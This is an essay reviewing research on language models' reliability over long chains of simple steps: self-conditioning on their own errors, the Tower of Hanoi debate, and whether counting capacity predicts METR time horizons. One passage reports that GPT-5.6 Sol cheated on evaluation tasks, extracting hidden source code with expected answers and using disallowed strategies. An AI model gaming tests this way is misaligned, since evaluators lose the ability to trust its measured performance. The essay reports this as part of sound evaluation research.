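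The first turn makes the task look easier than it is, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number in the dictionary. Sinha and colleagues' tests of the separate operations are more informative. Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty therefore seems to be keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

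*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It scores the parts of each step separately on Qwen3 models of the same sizes, and finds that inserting blocks of text into the prompt lowers scores on the running counter far more than on the rest of the step.

### Errors that breed errors

Scores on ProcBench also fell with length, but Sinha and colleagues examined the cause more closely by measuring turn accuracy. This metric counts a step as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Turn accuracy fell as the runs continued, so the chance of a new mistake at each step was rising.

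Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer, or because the model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation history at a chosen rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. The length was the same in every condition, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the inserted errors.

With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length does matter. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It makes sense for a system trained to predict likely text, because a conversation full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another.

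Self-conditioning explains why models do so badly after their first mistake, but not why they make that mistake. A run counts as failed from its first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes to copy, so self-conditioning doesn't account for Qwen3-32B falling below 50% within 15 turns. Its effect on later steps matters most in work where someone could still repair an early mistake.

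Qwen3 models with thinking turned on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their chains of thought didn't refer back to earlier answers, and the setup removed the chains of thought of earlier turns from the conversation, so the old mistakes could influence them less. Their training may also have favored correct results over likely continuations. Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

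Other remedies had mixed results:

- Showing the model only the most recent turns helped a lot. This works here because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past, which isn't true of most tasks.
- Asking the model to check its earlier total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used up the space for text sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.
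- Taking a majority vote over many answers helped only slightly, even with as many tokens as a chain of thought would have used.

Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed runs by AI agents. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from planted errors, since an agent may repeat a mistake just because it doesn't know a better approach.

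### Over 2,000 steps in one answer

In a second experiment, the model got all the words at once and had to return only the final total. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words the model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 fell short of that threshold with more than six words. The best models of 2025 could handle many more words when they used a chain of thought. The last column below gives the results as error rates, calculated using the formula with s = 0.8.

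| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 could handle runs five times as long as Claude could, but their implied step accuracies differ by only 0.04 percentage points. The lengths are rough, since Sinha and colleagues ran each of these models only 20 to 50 times. A model can also add the numbers in groups and combine the results, instead of adding them one by one. This shortcut is harder to use when multiplying a chain of small matrices, and on that task too, models could do almost nothing without a chain of thought and much more with one.

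Later tests use other tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 2,176 steps. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computes MD5, a standard procedure that turns data into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. A model that got each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no correction, would complete such a chain only 14% of the time. The experiment repeated the basic arithmetic operations to make them reliable, so the result reflects the whole system more than the model's unaided accuracy.

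Results look much worse when the steps are demanding. *LongCoT*, a set of 2,500 problems in fields such as chemistry and chess, requires long chains of steps, each of which frontier models can handle on its own. At its release, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. The model must also decide how the steps fit together, so the scores reflect both planning and execution. Newer models still do worse on complicated tasks as the tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for 3D scenes that unfold in stages, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell less when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

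### Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment

The best-known dispute about long runs of simple steps concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made the puzzles larger until the models failed. Most of the argument has been about the Tower of Hanoi.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 to the second peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each additional disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. That is 7 moves for 3 disks, 255 for 8, and 32,767 for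 15.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. One illegal move made the answer wrong, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect at five disks. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and accuracy then dropped to zero. Beyond a certain number of disks, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens.

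Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm for the puzzle into the prompt. Accuracy didn't improve, and the collapse came at about the same number of disks. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Carrying out a given algorithm should take much less work than finding a solution.
2. With the algorithm in the prompt, the model only has to carry it out.
3. Accuracy nevertheless collapses at about the same size.
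4. The models therefore have trouble executing logical steps, as well as finding solutions.
5. The models therefore lack a general ability to reason beyond a certain level of complexity.

The second step is weaker than it looks. The supplied algorithm is recursive: it solves the puzzle by calling itself on smaller stacks, so the model still has to work out the order of the moves and keep track of unfinished calls. By contrast, the steps that helped GPT-4o mini sort letters specified exactly what to write after each one. Apple's prompt also made the algorithm optional, saying that the model "can use this algorithm as a scratchpad", so ignoring it was not a failure to follow instructions.

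The models probably knew this famous algorithm already, in which case supplying it would change nothing. Shojaee and colleagues answer this objection in the revised paper with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But that algorithm tries possible moves one after another and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so the experiment doesn't test execution alone.

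For the Tower of Hanoi, the fourth step is still reasonable. If the models already knew the algorithm, their failures when the prompt didn't include it were probably failures of execution too. It is much less reasonable to conclude from this that the models lack general reasoning ability.

### What a small error rate does to 255 moves

The table shows how often a model would solve the puzzle if it made each move correctly with a fixed probability and never corrected itself.

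| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that makes the right move 99 times out of 100 can clearly carry out the steps, but it fails 92% of eight-disk puzzles. Its accuracy falls from 73% with five disks to below 1% with nine, which looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks. A collapse therefore shows that the model isn't reliable enough for a task of that length, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason or execute the algorithm.

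A single error can make every later step wrong. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints an attempt by the small model Qwen3-4B at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. The model's first illegal move was the 23rd. It kept making invalid moves for 40 more steps, then wrote after move 63 that all the disks had reached the third peg.

But a constant error rate doesn't fully fit Apple's results. If "almost perfect" at five disks means 95% accuracy, independent errors would give 66% at eight disks, but most models scored close to zero. Shojaee and colleagues also report that models sometimes made their first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but after more than 100 moves with 10. With a constant error rate, the first error would come after about the same number of moves on average, regardless of the number of disks.

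Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a possible explanation for the steeper fall. They propose that a model reads earlier tokens with small inaccuracies. When the text consists of many similar tokens, these inaccuracies tend to push in the same direction, so they add up instead of averaging out. The model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the amount of noise and one for how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. When the second number is 2, the formula reduces to

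accuracy = 1 − e^(−k/c²)

where c is the length of the task and k is larger for a more precise model. Accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks and then falls quickly. If c is the number of moves, a model that solves 95% of five-disk puzzles would solve only about 4% of eight-disk puzzles.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the results well, and much better than a formula that assumes independent errors, partly because they fitted its two parameters separately for each task and model. It failed completely on one task until they modified it. Still, the results show that a sudden collapse in accuracy can come from small errors adding up, without any loss of the ability to reason.

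Apple's revised paper also considers whether chance causes the collapse. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with this randomness turned off. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with randomness it still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This rules out random picking as the main cause, but not small errors in the model's computation, which remain without it. Each number of disks also has only one standard starting position, so without randomness a model should give nearly the same answer every time. Its accuracy at each size will then be close to either 0% or 100%, which makes a sudden drop almost guaranteed.

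### Was there enough room for the answer?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, is the most widely shared reply to Apple. One of its objections is that the models ran out of tokens. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a 15-disk puzzle would need about 328,000, more than five times the limit. No model could have passed that test, and Apple's revision removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

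The token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. The comment's first version assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which would have used up the limit at about seven disks. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit.

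The corrected version argues instead that models choose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early probably accounts for some failures on large puzzles and fits Apple's finding that chains of thought became shorter. But a model that stops early leaves a correct, unfinished list. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the typical first error at eight disks was an incorrect move around the 40th or 50th. Models may still have made more mistakes on larger puzzles because they put less work into them, even where lack of space was not a cause.

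Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new request started from the position the previous moves had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks, so shorter answers didn't solve the problem.

Splitting the answer doesn't shorten the task, though, because every move still has to be right. It also adds a difficulty, since the usual algorithm starts from a full stack and a model that starts in the middle has to work out its next move from the position alone. *LEAD* (2026) reports that dividing up a task is necessary for stable execution over long runs, so Gemini's failure may be due more to this way of dividing the puzzle than to splitting in general.

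Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse and began to have trouble at four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. An error rate per move doesn't measure this kind of failure.

### River crossings that nobody can make

In Apple's River Crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple used a three-person boat for all puzzles with more than three pairs. That boat makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs, but the original test still counted every failure on those puzzles against the models.

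This objection is correct, and Apple's revision limits the test to fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues maintain that their conclusion stands, because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution. That reply is fair, because a low error rate per move can't explain this result. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would complete all 11 about 90% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong at about the fourth move.

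Models therefore fail at River Crossing mainly in finding a solution, rather than in carrying one out as on the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few examples of large River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. If so, the result resembles the drop in accuracy on less familiar versions of other tasks.

The difficulty also depended on the model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles. It had little trouble with a boat for two, which can carry at most three pairs across. It also had little trouble with a boat for four, where many sequences of moves work, even with 100 pairs and solutions of up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solutions are short but almost no other sequences of moves work.

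### Writing a program in place of the moves

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials to give a precise success rate, but the result is plausible because a correct program needs only a few lines.

Lawsen later described the whole comment as a joke, meant as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Lawsen realised this had been a mistake after a researcher in the field mentioned regularly reviewing conference submissions of about the same quality. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the comment was full of errors. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used this to dismiss it as a rebuttal. Whatever Lawsen intended, the comment was right that Apple's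 test wrongly included unsolvable puzzles, but its original calculation of output limits was wrong.

Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues in remarks quoted by The Decoder that a model which explains the method and offers code has a functional understanding of the task. He also argues that a model with a code interpreter can solve it. On this view, shorter chains of thought on large puzzles could reflect good judgement, since listing thousands of moves by hand is error-prone.

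Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, and that giving a model a tool would hide whether it can reason. They compare this to a maths exam in which students have to integrate by hand although software could do it. They also doubt that a model that can't execute steps reliably could write complex programs.

Both sides are partly right. Writing the program shows that the model can state the procedure, which is evidence against blaming the collapse on a failure to understand the puzzle. It doesn't show that the model can carry out the procedure, which is what Apple tested by supplying the algorithm. The program is also a standard textbook example, so a model may have memorised it. Asking for a program that starts from an arbitrary arrangement of disks would test understanding better.

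Apple's last point doesn't follow. A program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks is a few lines long, while the list of moves has 32,767 entries. A model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete the list correctly only about 4% of the time, but with the same accuracy per token it would almost always write the program correctly.

How much a program helps depends on what input the model has to give it. The Tower of Hanoi program needs only the number of disks, whereas a program that counts a long row of identical letters needs the whole row, which the model may copy incorrectly. Programs also help less when the steps are hard to define. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses a flight by weighing times, baggage rules and reviews, where the model has to do at least some of the steps itself.

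## Do scores on these tasks carry over to other work?

Hardly anyone needs a language model to list 255 moves of a puzzle or to count a row of a's. Results on such tasks matter mainly if they are informative about other work, which can mean three different things:

- Models that score higher on the small task also do better elsewhere. To show this, researchers need scores for many models on both, and a check that the link doesn't arise just because better models are better at everything.
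- Other work needs the ability that the small task tests. This takes an experiment that weakens the ability, or raises the demand for it, and changes nothing else.
- Training on the small task improves other abilities. This takes two models that differ only in that training.

Each of these can be true without the others. For example, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but reading doesn't depend on shoe size.

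### Counting capacity and 66 benchmarks

Dai and Fan compared counting capacity, the length up to which a model usually counts identical items exactly, with public scores on 66 benchmarks. They used rank correlations, which are 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.24 with Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), 0.31 with SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) and 0.60 with GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

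Three benchmarks had much higher correlations. One was the time horizon from METR, a testing organisation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR estimates it from more than a hundred software tasks.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with counting capacity | After controlling for general capability |
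|---|---|---|
| Balrog (games) | 0.87 (16 models) | 0.07 (13 models) |
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) | 0.80 (49 models) | 0.30 (43 models) |
| METR's time horizon | 0.78 (27 models) | 0.74 (24 models) |

The last column controls for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It shows whether, among models with similar index values, those that count further also do better on the benchmark. The link mostly disappears for Balrog and WeirdML but remains for METR's horizon, as four models with nearly the same index value illustrate.

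| Model | Index | Counting capacity | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 627 | 100 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | 382 | 75 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 142.0 | At least 71 | 31 minutes |
| o1 | 142.7 | At least 66 | 39 minutes |

In other groups of similar models, counting ability and time horizon match less closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro counts slightly further than o3 (120 items against 103), but its time horizon is less than half as long (39 minutes against 91).

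With 66 benchmarks and the usual 5% threshold, about three would pass by chance even if none were related to counting. Dai and Fan therefore multiplied the p-value for METR's horizon by the number of benchmarks, and the result was still below 0.004.

That correction doesn't protect against errors in the data, and the entry for a model listed as deepseek-chat looks doubtful. Its index value is 146.5, while a version from March 2025 has 137.1, although the two have the same counting capacity and similar horizons (18.5 and 23.1 minutes). The higher value may belong to a later model with the same name. The rounded figures in Dai and Fan's table give a controlled correlation of 0.73 for all 24 models, but about 0.63 without this entry. The corrected p-value would then be about 0.1, so the result would no longer be statistically significant. A link probably still exists, but the evidence for it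 is weaker than the published figure suggests.

Counting capacity also adds little to predictions of a model's horizon. When Dai and Fan predicted the horizons of one company's models from other companies' models, the index alone explained 81% of the variation. Adding counting capacity raised this to 90%, but when they resampled the models, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −24 to +30 percentage points. Counting capacity can't explain why horizons have grown so much, either. Over four releases of Claude Opus, the horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600.

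### Eleven hours of software work, 96 letters

If long work required the ability to count identical items, a model that lost much of that ability should get worse at long work. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.4 comes close to a natural test of this. GPT-5.6 Sol loses count at 94 to 96 items, about half as many as GPT-5.4, but its time horizon is probably longer. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and estimated its horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours, compared with 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4.

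METR doesn't consider the 11.3-hour estimate robust, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures. Counting them as successes would put the horizon above 270 hours, and leaving them out would put it at 71 hours, so all three estimates are above GPT-5.4's. The two models also differ in many ways besides counting, so comparing them isn't a controlled experiment.

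Some of the cheating used strategies that the task disallowed, and a model capable of finding those strategies could presumably have understood the rule against them. A model gains almost nothing by breaking the rules of a sorting or counting task, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that it will follow rules when it would benefit from breaking them.

The same contrast appears in mathematics. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that, in any network that stays connected when any single link is removed, loops can be chosen so that every link lies on exactly two of them. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model, on problems that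 had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Dai and Fan didn't measure Astra's counting capacity, so only the GPT-5.6 Sol result can be compared directly with a counting limit.

### A weakness that other work avoids

This contrast may mean that identical items are a special case. A model that loses track during software work can go back and read file names, error messages and test results, but a row of a's has nothing comparable to check.

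An experiment by Dai and Fan shows this recovery. They gave Gemma 4 26B a short history in which objects swapped places twice, and asked where an object was. They left the text unchanged but replaced the model's internal activity at the second swap with activity from a history that had a different first swap. When Gemma answered immediately, it gave the location from the other history in 28% to 59% of cases, depending on the setup, compared with 13% to 39% after a control edit that changed nothing.

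They then turned reasoning on for 40 histories in which the edit had changed the answer. One reply was cut off. In 38 of the other 39, Gemma retraced the swaps in its chain of thought and put the object in the right place. The edit had given the model a false running state, and rereading the text corrected it. The same kind of edit carried a false count forward in the counting experiments, but a model can't correct a count of identical items in this way.

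### A weakness that longer work will expose

The other reading is that long unsupervised work involves information that changes with every step and isn't written down anywhere. Dai and Fan cite a research hypothesis that draws on every result so far, including the failures. Even if a researcher writes down each result, someone still has to combine them into the hypothesis.

Dai and Fan acknowledge that it's unclear why an ability that works without notes should predict how long a task agents can complete, since agents can write notes. They suggest that a model has to reread its notes and combine them in a single pass at each step, so how much it can handle without writing anything down limits how many notes it can use. They propose testing this by varying the size of the notes, but haven't run the experiment.

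The evidence from object tracking is mixed. With reasoning off, the number of swaps a model could follow correlated with its counting capacity at 0.66 across 22 models, but at only 0.31 without the five Anthropic models. The number of swaps correlated with METR's horizon at 0.44 across 14 models. If long tasks depended on keeping track of things in general without writing them down, this correlation should be about as high as the one for counting, but 14 models are too few to be sure.

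Agents' failures also don't look much like a capacity running out. When METR gave a GPT-5 agent tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something besides a task's length must also matter. By contrast, the same models' ability to count exactly collapses within a narrow range of input lengths.

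The first reading therefore fits better for software tasks of up to about a day. The second is harder to rule out for the work it describes, because METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score them. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. Its measurements also become unreliable above 16 hours.

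An easier check would be to see whether METR's horizons keep growing in newer versions of Claude Opus. Counting capacity fell sharply between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but METR's list, last updated in May 2026, had no horizon for 4.7. If the newer versions' horizons kept growing, it would be hard to argue that counting capacity limits performance on long tasks.

### Practice that never runs out

An instance generator can always produce new questions, which protects a test from memorised answers and also allows unlimited practice. A program can mark millions of attempts without human help. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question, the program rewards a correct answer, and training makes similar answers more likely.

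Stojanovski and colleagues built their library of generators for this purpose and measured how far the training carried over. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one category of task at a time, then tested it on other categories, including some on which it had previously done very poorly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
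| Algorithmic tasks | Arithmetic | 29.6% | 45.2% |
| Algorithmic tasks | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Graph problems | 19.8% | 28.9% |
| Algebra | ARC (visual pattern puzzles) | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |

Training on the algorithmic category, which is the closest to sorting and string manipulation, gave the largest gains in other categories. But the gains across categories are suspiciously large compared with those within a category. When the researchers held back one task from the category they were training on, accuracy on that task rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithmic tasks and 6.3 in arithmetic. In games it rose from zero to 3.3%, which is one or two problems out of 50, yet similar training on games raised the model's algebra score by 22 points.

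Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format. The reward included a bonus for correct formatting, and a model that learns the format will probably score higher in every category because the checking program can find its answers. Kung and Peng concluded that gains from instruction tuning can also come from this kind of learning. Stojanovski and colleagues' results count only correct answers, but a correct answer that the program can't find presumably counts as wrong. Training another copy of the model on the format alone would show how much of the gain comes from format.

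Results on established mathematics benchmarks are less exposed to this problem. Training on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks raised Qwen's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%. The same kind of training raised the score of a similarly sized Llama model only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both models gained half a point, well within the margin of error. The benefit therefore depends on both the model and the tasks, and none of this training used lists or strings.

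Training a model on one string task can make it worse at another. In Xu and Ma's experiment, Llama 3 got worse at counting the different letters in a word after it was trained to count occurrences of one letter.

### Sorting lists before reading text

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took models that had never seen any text and first trained them on one kind of short exercise, such as sorting a random sequence, copying it, reversing it or removing duplicates. They then trained the models on ordinary text, code or mathematics and compared them with identical models that had skipped the exercises.

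About 2 million tokens of exercises were enough to make a clear difference. On web text, the models with this warm-up needed only 55% of the usual data to reach the usual accuracy at predicting the next token. On code they needed 67%, and on mathematics 86%, after about 10 million tokens of exercises. The advantage persisted in models with 1.3 billion parameters. A smaller model also solved some of the short programming problems in the MBPP benchmark, while an otherwise identical model without the warm-up solved none in up to 80 attempts.

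The structure of the exercises seems to matter. In tests on very small models, the benefit disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the sequences, keeping the same symbols but removing the pattern.

But the transfer was uneven. Sorting exercises helped with natural language but not with pure code. In the very small models, practice at removing duplicates raised later accuracy at sorting from 82.7% to 93.5%, but lowered accuracy at adding numbers written backward from 76.4% to 44.6%. It raised accuracy at retrieving one item from a long list only from 11.3% to 18.9%. When the researchers kept just the attention layers, which move information between positions, and reset the rest, retrieval accuracy rose to 88.9%. Evidently, the practice had trained something useful for retrieval into the attention layers, but its effects on the rest of the model interfered.

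This is good evidence that small list tasks use some of the same mechanisms as language and code. It doesn't show that a finished model's sorting score predicts how well it writes, because the experiments compare training methods, not scores. The models are also tiny by current standards, and later studies have so far expanded the range of exercises more than the size of the models. *Reasoning Core* (2026) extends the approach to more varied generators, and the controlled experiments in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) use models with about 12.7 million parameters.

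### How much any benchmark score can predict

Critics argue that benchmark scores in general are a poor guide to ability. Developers aim for high scores, so a test loses value as they train towards it. Few benchmark designers check whether a task that requires intelligence from a person also requires it from a machine, and sorting obviously doesn't. Scores also often drop when someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter.

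Much of the evidence from list and string tasks supports critics who doubt that scores carry over to other work. Tülu 3 did far worse on new kinds of requirement than on familiar ones, and o3's accuracy at counting depended heavily on what it was counting. Scores also depend on the settings, even when the same generators produce the tasks. When Stojanovski and colleagues switched from easy to hard settings, o3-mini's score fell by 26 percentage points on algorithmic tasks and 72 on code.

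The best reply is to concede most of this for any single benchmark and rely on the average of many. The quirks of individual tests partly cancel out, and the average predicts performance on tests that aren't included in it. For example, the Epoch index explained 81% of the variation in METR's horizons for companies whose models hadn't been used to fit the prediction.

A critic can answer that METR's tasks are also a benchmark, and that they are cleaner than most real work. The mathematical results are harder to dismiss, because the proof of an open conjecture could not have been in the training data. But OpenAI describes its ten results as a selection, so they are evidence of what a model can achieve, not of how often it succeeds.

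A score on one small task can misrepresent a model's overall ability because it isn't averaged with scores on other tasks. One version of GPT-3.5 from 2023 has a counting capacity of 50, and Kimi K3, a far more capable model from 2026, has about the same capacity.
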